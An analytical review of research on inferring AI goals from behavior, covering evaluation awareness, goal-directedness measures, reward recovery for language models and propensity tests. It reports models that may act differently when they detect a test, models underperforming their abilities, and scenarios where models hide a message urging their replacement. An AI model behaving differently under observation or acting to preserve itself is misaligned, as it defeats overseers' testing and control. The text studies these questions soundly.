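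Assuming that the observer can measure the agent's utility rules out cases like CoinRun, where the agent had learned a substitute goal. Bellot and colleagues relax this assumption by supposing that the system uses its own measure of health, and that at least 90 percent of the patients who recover by the official measure are also healthy by the system's. The bounds then weaken from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, both bounds return to −1.

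### Agents that can tell when they are being tested

The agents in CoinRun had no idea that anybody was testing them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what tests can establish about a model that may behave differently when it notices one. His theorem has three assumptions:

- the tester sees the model's behavior in only a finite set of interactions
- the possible policies include some that depend on a signal correlated with being tested
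- two of the hypotheses about the model imply the same behavior in the tested interactions and different behavior elsewhere

Therefore, no test confined to those interactions can distinguish these two hypotheses, because if both give every action the same probability throughout the test, they also give every possible result the same probability.

The third assumption nearly states the conclusion. The proof doesn't really need the second, because two hypotheses could agree in the tests and disagree elsewhere for any reason, as with the guest who might want coffee or something hot. Santos-Grueiro describes the result as conditional and says it doesn't make testing useless. The result shows that a perfect test record is compatible with bad behavior elsewhere, but not that such behavior is likely.

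Evaluation awareness matters more than the proof suggests, because it undermines the usual answer to the problem of finite tests. A tester doesn't have to see everything if the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will face. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of those situations, a random sample of 1,000 would miss this about once in 23,000 tries, whatever the model's goal is. But if the model can recognize the tests, they are no longer a fair sample of its behavior.

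How much a model's behavior can differ between testing and deployment depends on how well it can tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro proves the bound V ≤ √(2I), where V is the largest possible difference between the probability of some kind of action in testing and its probability in deployment, and I is the amount of information that the model's input carries about which of the two it is in. If the input carries none, the model must behave the same way in both. Relatedly, if the best possible guesser, seeing tests and real uses equally often, could tell them apart only 55 percent of the time, the probability of any kind of action can differ by at most 10 percentage points. This limit would not be reassuring if the action were disastrous, since a model that recognized just one real opportunity in a thousand and acted on it could stay well within the limit.

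A small simulation shows how a large test can miss such a difference. Santos-Grueiro programmed two agents to get past lava in a grid. One was always careful, and the other was careful only when it saw plenty of guardrails, which all the test layouts had. In 100,000 test runs each, both failed about 0.01 percent of the time. In deployment, where the guardrails were missing half the time, the careful agent failed in 0.02 percent of runs and the other in 48 percent. A dozen tests without guardrails would almost certainly have exposed the second agent, even though another million with them would not have helped.

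Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to give one of two harmless labels, depending on whether its instructions announced a test. It did this perfectly on new questions when the announcement was worded as in training, but mostly failed when he rephrased it. He takes the ease of this training as evidence against the idea that learning naturally favors consistent behavior. But he rewarded the inconsistency directly, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn to behave this way, not that ordinary training would teach it to.

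### How well do models recognize tests?

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use, and asked questions such as whether each conversation came from a benchmark. A model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing at random would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For each of the three companies whose models they compared over time, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues cite 2025 measurements by Needham and colleagues, whose best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of models carrying out tasks with tools.

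These scores depend on details of the method. Models tended to rate conversations with Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use, whichever model was judging, and the identity of the model in the conversation accounted for 11 percent of the variation in the ratings. The wording of the question also matters. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost always answered that the purpose was to get practical work done, and usually also answered that the conversation came from an evaluation. Both answers are defensible, since a good test of practical work looks like practical work, but it is hard to tell from them whether the model had detected a test.

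*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) objects to measuring whether models recognize tests by asking them, because a model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. One alternative is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioning that it might be in a test in 20 percent of cases early in training and 80 percent later. This method probably underestimates how often models recognize tests, because a model may recognize one without mentioning it.

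It is less clear how much this recognition changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, who compared how often 25 models complied with requests when they appeared to be observed and when they did not. The difference was above 1 percent for only five models. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that mentioning a test had little effect on a model's behavior.

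*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that provides evidence on the other side. Researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to mention being tested, and in some cases it then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. This is closer to a test of cause and effect than a comparison of situations that may differ in other ways. However, changing a model's internal activity can have side effects, so the model's failure to notice the test may not explain all of the extra misbehavior.

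These studies make Santos-Grueiro's second assumption realistic for current models, but they don't show that most models use what they notice to hide bad behavior. A developer would need to check each model for this.

### What developers can do that a waiter cannot

Developers can return a model to exactly the state it was in before a test, change one word and try again. People remember earlier tests, so repeating a test on them doesn't recreate exactly the same situation. Developers can also run thousands of copies of a model at once, or read off the probability it gives to each possible next word. Many of the results on recovering rewards from noisy choices assume that the observer knows such probabilities exactly, which is unrealistic for people but often close to true for models. Even with this access, the observer still needs the right theory of how the model's goal leads to those probabilities.

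Developers can also choose the agent's environments, as the remedy in the theorems on identification from several environments requires, but it is hard to think of the right ones. Langosco and colleagues learned that their agent would go through the wall only because they thought to build a wall that allowed it. Armstrong and colleagues describe a method from their company that helps with this, though its details are proprietary. The method let an agent explore 50 levels with the coin in new places, without any reward, and then produced two candidate reward functions that both fitted the training levels. A person looked at a picture for each and picked the one with the coin. After further training on the chosen reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. That is a useful gain from a single answer, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels,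 and the method had to distinguish only two goals in a simple game.

Another advantage is that developers can train many agents of the same design with different rewards or in different environments, as Langosco and colleagues did when they varied how often the coin moved. Developers can learn from this how training turns a reward into a policy, but not how an agent turns its own goal into a policy, since the training reward and the goal the agent learns may differ. This knowledge can still help them predict behavior, which is what they need for extrapolation.

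Finally, developers have the training record. In CoinRun, the record could not show whether the agent had learned to go to the coin or to go right, because both earned the same reward in every level. But anyone who looked through the levels could see that the coin was always by the right-hand wall, and so know what to test. A large language model's training record is much too long for anyone to list everything that always accompanied a good answer.

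In reinforcement learning, "answer well" and "answer well when someone is scoring" are known to earn the same reward, because every answer that shapes the model receives a score. Langosco and colleagues could separate the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the wall by moving the coin in 2 percent of the training levels. Developers can't do quite the same here, because an answer that nobody scores has no effect on the model in this kind of training. They can only make the scored situations look as much as possible like the ones that nobody will score.

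## Can a formal measure of goal-directedness tell one goal from another?

A developer might first ask whether a trained model has goals at all, and then what they are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behavior. A falling stone fails this test, because Newton's laws predict its path better than the idea that it wants to reach the ground. Several researchers have turned the test into a numerical measure called goal-directedness. They calculate it by comparing an agent's behavior with what we would predict if it had a particular goal, so the measure might also be expected to show which goal the agent has.

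### How much does a goal help us predict the agent?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It starts from a given utility function U. An agent may pursue U well or badly, so they don't simply compare the agent with a perfect one. For every average utility that some policy could attain, they take the most random policy that attains it. This policy assumes a level of success and as little else as possible. In a Markov decision process, these policies are the maximum-causal-entropy agents, one for each value of the rationality parameter β, including negative values. MEG is how much better the best of them predicts the agent than a uniform guess does:

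MEG(π, U) = max over p of E[ Σ ( log p(action taken) − log(1/number of actions) ) ]

Here p ranges over the most random policies, the sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what an agent with policy π does.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be at either end. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. If U is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the mouse's average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Other policies attain 0.6 too. A lopsided mouse might always go left when the cheese is on the left, but go right only 60 percent of the time when it is on the right. The most random policy that attains 0.6 goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time on both sides. The average log probability that it gives to the mouse's actual choices is

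0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

A uniform guess gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

The lopsided mouse also scores 0.19, because MEG counts only the predictability that the goal explains. Someone who knew about the mouse's preference for the left could predict its moves well enough to score 0.36.

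MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent gets a reward of 10 in the goal square, −10 on cliff squares and −1 elsewhere, and a wind sometimes blows it toward the cliff. They took a policy that was optimal for this reward and made it deviate at random on a fixed share of moves. Its goal-directedness score for the true reward was 2.4 when it deviated on 10 percent of moves, 0.2 at 50 percent and less than 0.01 at 90 percent.

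They also used a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that scored highest. With deviations on 10 percent of moves, it found one that scored 26.1, more than ten times the score of the reward behind the policy. Someone who took the highest-scoring goal for the agent's real one would therefore have been wrong. The likely reason for the gap is that MEG assumes agents make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose more utility, whereas this agent was as likely to deviate beside the cliff as anywhere else.

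### Goals that always get the same score

Multiplying a utility function by a nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, never changes MEG. This is sensible, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. A simpler measure that fixed β at 1 would lack this property. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the average log probability would be −0.13 under U and −0.018 under 2U, even though the mouse's behavior is the same and both functions represent the same preferences. MEG avoids this because it uses the β that fits best, and halving β cancels the doubling.

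But the multiplier may also be negative, so the mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 both for the goal of getting cheese and for the goal of avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the agent's results are an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely by chance as consistent success. They mention that one could give a negative score to any agent that does worse than chance. That would distinguish the two goals, but only by assuming that agents tend to get what they want.

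MEG also can't distinguish the sitter from the climber if they have no checkout deadline. Their rewards differ only by potential shaping, so the same policies are the most random at each level of success for both goals. Both goals therefore predict a guest's behavior equally well.

One of MacDermott and colleagues' theorems is about means and ends. Suppose a guest's choice of drink affects how awake she feels only through the amount of caffeine in it. Then her score for goals about caffeine is at least as high as her score for goals about being awake. This is because, for any utility function for wakefulness, we can give each amount of caffeine the average utility that results from it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions, so any prediction that follows from wanting to be awake also follows from some goal about caffeine.

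MacDermott and colleagues point out the practical advantage that an observer doesn't have to look far ahead. An agent with goals for next week will also appear to have goals for tomorrow, provided that it can affect next week only through tomorrow. However, this means the observer can't tell from the score whether the guest wants caffeine for its own sake. That distinction would matter to the waiter if the hotel started serving coffee that doesn't wake people up.

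### An unknown goal and the list of candidates

When the agent's goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score for every utility function in a chosen class and take the highest, so the result depends on the class. If the class includes utility functions over the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score because, as in the greedy explanation, the agent could want to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about things other than the agent's actions, such as which square it ends up in. They note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it outputs would not be very informative.

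A class that is too narrow causes the opposite error. If the agent pursues something nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend reading MEG as the evidence for goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides.

In their second CliffWorld experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and scored an optimal policy for each version:

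| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Highest score found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly fell as the goal grew, because more policies do well on a larger, easier goal, which makes success weaker evidence of trying. The search kept finding high scores because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behavior better. So an agent whose reward treats four squares as equally good looks like an agent that wants only the nearest ones. In the first row, the search found a lower score than the true reward's. The search can miss the best candidate, so its result is only a lower bound on the best score.

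MEG also describes behavior only in the situations the agent encounters. In CoinRun's training levels, where the coin is always beside the wall, "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" would get nearly the same score.

### A goal or a set of reflexes?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares explaining behavior by a goal with explaining it by reflexes. An observer watches an object move around a grid that contains four colored balloons. If the object is an agent, its goal is to reach one of the balloons, and it takes a best step toward that balloon with probability 1 − ε. If it is a device, it follows a table of reflexes, such as "turn right at a wall", that depend only on its last move and what is in front of it. The observer starts with equal confidence in the two descriptions, averages over all goals and values of ε for the agent and all reflex tables for the device,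 and applies Bayes' rule.

The verdicts mostly matched what a person would say. The odds were over 200 million to one that the object was a device when it ran in circles for 25 steps, and about 900 to one that it was an agent when it went straight to a balloon. When the object took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, the odds were nearly 100,000 to one that it was an agent, because a reflex table is unlikely to lead to the balloon at all.

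This method can distinguish goals on its list once they predict different moves. But the choice of list can also change whether the method concludes that the object has a goal at all. On one path, the object headed for one balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to another. When the observer considered only agents with one fixed goal, a device explained this path far better than an agent did. When Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, an agent explained it better than a device, by an even larger margin.

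How the observer measures simplicity also matters. Under a prior based on program length alone, any agent can be redescribed as a device by putting the planning procedure inside the device, which adds only a fixed length to the program. Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner relies on the same trick. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing running time, but their formula for agents does not penalize the planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of the goal twice. They give no principle for choosing that penalty, and they describe the final probability as subjective.

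The method can fail on even the simplest question about a goal. Suppose a waiter sees a guest take coffee on ten mornings in a row. Orseau and colleagues' basic formula treats every ε from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability of ten coffees is then the average of (1 − ε)¹⁰ if the guest wants coffee and the average of ε¹⁰ if the guest wants tea. Both averages are 1/11, so the waiter would still think the two preferences equally likely. The problem is milder in the grid, where an agent has four directions to choose from and can go wrong in several ways. The waiter could rule out values of ε above one half, but he would again be assuming that guests usually get what they want.

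Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for signs of a narrow goal. In a simulated taxi game, they trained 50 policies on random sparse reward functions, which give rewards in very few states, and 50 on random reward functions without this restriction. They then trained 40 neural-network classifiers to tell which kind of reward function had produced a policy, and the classifiers did this well on new examples. Concentrated rewards therefore seem to affect behavior in a recognizable way. But the classifiers learned only to detect that the reward was concentrated, not to identify which states were rewarded. Sparseness is also a doubtful sign of determination. A hotel manager who wants every guest to be comfortable at every moment does not have a sparse goal, but she may be very determined to achieve it.

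### Effort toward a goal that the tester chose

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, avoid the problem of unknown goals by stating the goal in the prompt. They ask how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve it:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose the goal is a tall tower of toy blocks, and random choices would give an average height of 15 cm. If a model's abilities would let it reach 18 cm but it reaches only 17, its score is 2/3. A clumsy model can therefore outscore a skilled one, because it can score 1 by using its abilities fully, while a skilled model that makes little use of its abilities can score close to 0.

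The four tasks all involve between three and five blocks:

- Information gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block is typically off by about 10 percent, but the model may measure as often as it likes.
- Cognitive effort: divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- Plan and execute: choose such a division and build it, while the simulator sometimes replaces an action with a random one or inserts a passage from Wikipedia as a distraction.
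- Combined: do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each task's subtasks separately. For example, they asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In March and April 2025, they ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask for each number of blocks.

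Most models performed below their abilities on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built towers that were not the best possible. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building specified towers but no better than other models when it also had to plan them, so its score was lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

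The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. The score also changes somewhat with encouragement. On the information-gathering task, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when prompted to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, its performance remained far below what its abilities allowed.

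A low score may mean that the model makes little effort or that it is also pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring a block twenty times. They say that they assess only the goal in the prompt. A high score is also ambiguous, because the method assumes that a model makes a full effort on the short subtasks. A model that held back equally on the subtasks and the main task would seem to be doing its best. A developer can use this test to find out how hard a model works on a task, but not to discover a goal that nobody gave it.

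### Is goal-directedness a fact about the agent?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a chosen formal model fits a system. They argue against both measures based on behavior and attempts to find goals inside a system.

In Rajcic and Søgaard's first example, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every route is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the verdict in such cases may depend on how one draws the causal model. But MEG is zero in both, because when every policy earns the same utility, the uniform guess is the only policy in the comparison set. Zero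 is reasonable if the score measures evidence, since a mouse without cheese gives no evidence about whether it likes cheese. But Rajcic and Søgaard rightly insist that zero would be a bad answer to the question of what the mouse wants.

The point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or to secure it for later. An experimenter can test some of these possibilities, for example by swapping the cheese for a different kind, but one can always add another condition to the description of the goal. This happened in CliffWorld, where the search selected the four-square goal, which is narrower than the one the agent had been trained for. How much this matters depends on the decision being made. A waiter who has run out of one brand of coffee needs to know whether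 the guest would accept another, but not what the guest would want in situations that won't arise in the café.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the usual models contain a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese and each watches the other, a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing. An observer would have to model what each mouse believes about the other, and that calculation quickly becomes too large. They recommend studying how goal-directed behavior arises in realistic simulations with several agents. This is a good way to look for dangerous behavior, but the observer would still have to interpret the behavior in the simulations to say what the agents want.

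A measure that depends on the observer's assumptions can still yield predictions that anybody can check. If Orseau and colleagues' observer concludes that the object is heading for the green balloon, the object's next few moves may prove the observer wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. They reject the further claim that the score reveals a property the system has independently of the observer's model.

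Rajcic and Søgaard argue that different systems, or even different parts of one system, may implement the same goal in different ways. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. To test whether goals can be read from a system's internals, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks. They then trained a second classifier, called a probe, to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both linear and non-linear probes did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights.

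This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The weights of a linear network determine how it sorts every example. If the two tasks require different dividing lines, anyone with the weights could run the network on examples of both tasks and see which it gets right, so the weights must contain the information even though the probes didn't find it. If the same dividing line solves both tasks, the networks may hardly differ in what they do, leaving little for a probe to find. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the probes' limitations could explain the failure, but they discount this because both kinds of probe failed.

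The experiment is even weaker evidence about large language models. A network that sorts points into two groups has a task, but it doesn't plan or choose means to an end. The probes also had to find a code shared by many separately trained networks. Researchers who study a large model usually look for patterns in one network, and in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) instead of its weights. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it navigated a grid. Its probes could estimate the position of the goal square from the model's activations, with an average error of less than two squares even on a 15 by 15 grid. So information about a goal can be readable inside a large model. But this goal was marked on the map in the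 prompt, and a model can represent a place it has been told to reach without having any goal of its own.

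## What have attempts to infer language models' goals from behavior recovered?

Researchers can test a method for recovering goals by training a language model on a reward they know, then trying to infer that reward from the text the model writes. A group based mainly at Imperial College London did this in three studies, mostly with models it had trained to avoid toxic language. The reward functions it recovered distinguished toxic from harmless text well, and some were useful for training other models. It is less clear how closely these functions resembled the original reward, and the studies could not show what goals the models themselves had acquired.

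### Recovering a reward that the researchers already knew

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models (70 million and 410 million parameters) by reinforcement learning, using a toxicity classifier that gave higher rewards for less toxic text. They then paired harmless text from each trained model with toxic text from the same model before this training, and searched for a reward function that scored the harmless text higher. They considered only reward functions that were weighted sums of the numbers the network computes when it reads a text.

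The researchers first checked the result against sentences labeled as toxic or harmless. The recovered reward function classified 84 percent correctly for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger one, slightly more than the classifier that had supplied the original reward. Because the check measures agreement with the labels rather than with the original reward, outscoring the classifier is an odd kind of success. An exact copy of the original reward would have scored the same as the classifier.

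The result is also less informative about the model because each pair contained one harmless text and one toxic text, so the search amounted to training a new toxicity classifier. The search would probably have found something like toxicity even if the model had learned a different goal, such as writing bland sentences.

Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 rounds of the search. Eight of these functions classified text about equally well but assigned rewards of different sizes. Some gave large positive rewards to harmless text, and others gave large negative rewards to toxic text. The researchers see this variety as a strength, because each version may reflect a different human preference and developers can choose among them.

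Some of the variety may be what Amin and Singh called representational, since rewards of 10 for harmless text and 0 for toxic text express the same preference as 0 and −10. Differences in scale matter more than adding a constant, because developers usually weigh the reward against a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. We can learn little from 60 snapshots of one search about how many other reward functions would fit.

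The second check was to retrain the original models on the recovered reward. The smaller model had produced toxic text in response to 12.4 percent of test prompts. Training on the original reward reduced this to 6.7 percent, and training on the recovered reward reduced it to 6.2 percent. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7, 22.2 and 22.3 percent. The close match for the larger model is weak evidence, since the original reward had hardly changed its behavior.

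### Many rewards instead of one

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a probability distribution over reward functions, so that an auditor can see how much remains uncertain. They again compare text from a model before and after training, and assume that the trained model prefers its own text with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (reward of its own text − reward of the earlier text)))

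This is the Boltzmann model with α in place of β. The data again determine only the product of α and the difference in reward, so Bou and colleagues fix α in advance. Their distribution shows how uncertain the reward is if this model of choice is right, but not how uncertain the model itself is. With a negative α, they would have recovered the opposite rewards with the same apparent confidence.

They split the data into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next. The distribution narrowed every time, which they interpret as a reduction in non-identifiability. But such a distribution normally narrows as data come in, whether or not the assumptions behind it are true.

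The most informative check was again to train the original model on the recovered reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to get high scores by writing repetitive text that contained few toxic words but wandered off topic or broke off abruptly. Training on the rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original reward, and the text stayed fluent.

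Retraining is more demanding than classification because it pushes the model toward whatever text scores highest, even text unlike anything in the original pairs. Two reward functions can agree on all the pairs and still score such text differently. Similarly, the waiter's mistake about the tastes of the guest who loved porridge and detested kippers made no difference until the menu changed.

Bou and colleagues also show that the distribution can be used to flag unfamiliar text. The uncertainty about a text's reward had a correlation of 0.99 with a measure of how far the text was from the training data. This makes the uncertainty a useful warning, even though much of the correlation follows from the method. The method multiplies the uncertainty about each weight by the size of the corresponding feature, so texts with extreme features automatically get uncertain rewards.

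Toxicity is fairly easy to detect, since a few words often reveal it. When Bou and colleagues repeated the exercise with models trained to be helpful, the recovered reward picked the right text in about 73 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model eight times larger did hardly any better.

### The best classifier was not the closest reward

Some pairs are more informative than others. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) focus on pairs that the current reward function ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. For these pairs, they require the preferred text to score higher by a larger margin than usual. They prove that this shrinks the set of reward functions that fit.

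The theorem is correct but does little to reduce the ambiguity that matters. Suppose a reward function scores the preferred text in a difficult pair 0.5 higher than the other, and the method requires a difference of 2. This reward function counts as excluded under the theorem. But multiplying all its rewards by 4 produces a difference of 2, and the new reward function expresses the same preferences. Any reward function that ranks every pair correctly, without ties, meets the requirement if we multiply it by a large enough number. The method might still help in practice, because real searches end with some pairs ranked wrongly, and the stricter requirement affects which ones.

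Patel and colleagues did compare their results with the original reward directly. They used a distance that ignores differences in scale and added constants, so it is 0 for two reward functions that differ only in those ways and 2 for exact opposites. They also measured classification with the F1 score, which is high when a classifier catches most of the cases it is looking for and raises few false alarms. The table shows the results for one kind of search and two ways of finding the difficult pairs:

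| Method | F1 score | Distance from the original reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard search | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on difficult pairs, found using the true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on difficult pairs, found without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The version that classified best was further from the original reward than the standard search. The paper says this version came closest, but its own figures contradict that. Only the version that used the true labels came closer than the standard search, and an auditor who does not already know the reward would not have those labels.

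When Patel and colleagues retrained a model on a reward from their method, about 6 percent of its output was toxic, compared with 9 percent for the standard method and 4 percent for the original reward. So a recovered reward can be useful for training even if it only roughly matches the original.

All three studies assume that training moved the model toward what the reward favored, and that the model's new text therefore shows what it prefers. This is usually reasonable, but it leaves out goal misgeneralization. Like the CoinRun agents that learned to go right, a language model could learn to avoid certain words or subjects that often accompany toxic text. To distinguish that goal from avoiding toxicity itself, a researcher would have to give the model prompts for which the two goals call for different answers. Joselowitz and colleagues added toxic words to harmless sentences and found that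 the recovered reward fell, but this tested only the recovered reward.

### Guessing which character a model is playing

Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, made the inference easier by drawing up a list of possible answers. They told copies of the language model Llama 3.1-8B to play characters in a grid world, where they met other characters and found treasure. Each copy had one of four motivations: gaining wealth, staying safe, exploring or finishing quickly. It also had one of nine "belief systems" from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. These are moral outlooks more than beliefs about facts. Pairing each motivation with each belief system gives 36 profiles.

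After filtering, Starace and Soule had 10,338 games with about 1.2 million steps. They trained neural networks on most of the games and tested them on others. The networks identified the motivation 98 to 100 percent of the time, when guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. One type of network identified the belief system 24 percent of the time and another did so 34 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing.

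Starace and Soule attribute the gap to overlap between the behaviors. A character that wants wealth keeps picking up valuable things, whereas one that helps a stranger may be kind, following a rule or expecting a favor in return. Chaotic evil characters were the easiest to recognize, at 59 percent, and lawful neutral ones the hardest, at 23 percent. The networks' input also included the characters' questions about their surroundings, such as what a scepter was worth, so some of the evidence was close to a statement of the goal.

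Near-perfect accuracy on motivations doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the experiment supplied the assumptions that an observer needs under the theorem. The networks chose among four motivations, and none of the options combined a motivation with a planner that works against it. A character that wanted to be poor but always acted against its own wishes would have collected treasure, and the networks would have classified it as wanting wealth. The networks had also learned from thousands of labeled games how characters with each motivation behave. Starace and Soule kept only games in which the character's choices scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for consistency with its profile, which removed the characters that did not act on their assigned goals.

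A waiter could do just as well if every guest drew one of four cards with breakfast instructions and followed them, and he had already watched hundreds of guests with each card. He would soon know which card a new guest had drawn, but not what she would have ordered without it.

The poor results for belief systems don't confirm the theorem either, because the theorem concerns explanations that fit exactly the same policy. The nine belief systems probably led to somewhat different behavior that a better classifier could detect. Some of the characters may also have been unconvincing. In one example, a warden offered a chaotic evil character power over helpless prisoners, but the character reported his abuse to the authorities. This choice still scored 0.9 out of 1 for staying in character. Starace and Soule suspect that Llama's safety training often makes its villains behave too well.

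They then tested the networks, without retraining them, on games played by three other language models. Accuracy fell to between 59 and 64 percent on motivations and to between 11 and 22 percent on belief systems. The networks classified 99 percent of the games played by the largest model, Llama 3.3-70B, as lawful good, even though a judge found that it played its characters as faithfully as the others did. The networks had learned, in part, how Llama 3.1-8B expresses a goal, so a developer who relied on such a monitor would need to check it again for each new model.

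### Changing one part of the situation at a time

A tester who doesn't know which goals to put on the list can instead change the situation and see what makes a difference. If a model interferes with an attempt to shut it down, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the testers may have tried many versions of the scenario until one produced the interference. Testers often search this way, and such a search might make a model do almost anything. A low rate of interference is ambiguous too. The model may care little about its survival, or it may be reluctant to interfere with procedures that people have set up. In the second case, it might still protect itself from a threat that doesn't look like a shutdown.

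In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) use these examples to argue for measuring how a behavior changes with circumstances instead of how often it occurs. A model trying to preserve itself should interfere more when threatened with replacement and less when interfering would achieve nothing. The researchers tested 23 models in 11 scenarios. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could hide a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant.

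They varied 12 features of each scenario. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent that is pursuing a goal of its own, such as whether the agent is under threat or whether anyone will review its actions. The other six included instructions about how independently to act, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material. Because they set the features at random and independently of each other, they could estimate the effect of each one from 628,653 samples:

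odds of unsanctioned behavior = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Each c is the contribution of one feature, and b depends on the model and the scenario. A feature that doubles the odds raises a rate from 1 percent to about 2 percent, or from 33 percent to 50 percent.

Two strategic features, giving the model an explicit goal and creating a conflict between its goal and what people wanted, were among those with the largest effects. In 92 percent of the cases where either made a clear difference for a particular model and scenario, it increased unsanctioned behavior. Instructions not to misbehave and instructions about acting independently also had large effects. The strategic features accounted for slightly over half of what the 12 features explained, and this share showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

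Whether the behavior would achieve anything had only a small effect. This is some evidence that the models were not working toward an outcome, since an agent that wants to keep its job has little reason to hide a message if the decision has already been made. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that the models may not have noticed whether an action would work, because the scenarios often discussed threats and conflicts over several paragraphs but mentioned this more subtly.

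Even a large effect can have an innocent explanation. In one scenario, a user asked the model to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. Claude models from the 4.5 generation almost always sent it when their goals did not conflict with the user's, but when the goals conflicted, they often asked the user for clarification instead. This was counted as unsanctioned because time was short. The models may have been obstructing the user, but a careful assistant might also ask for confirmation before sending an email in the middle of a dispute.

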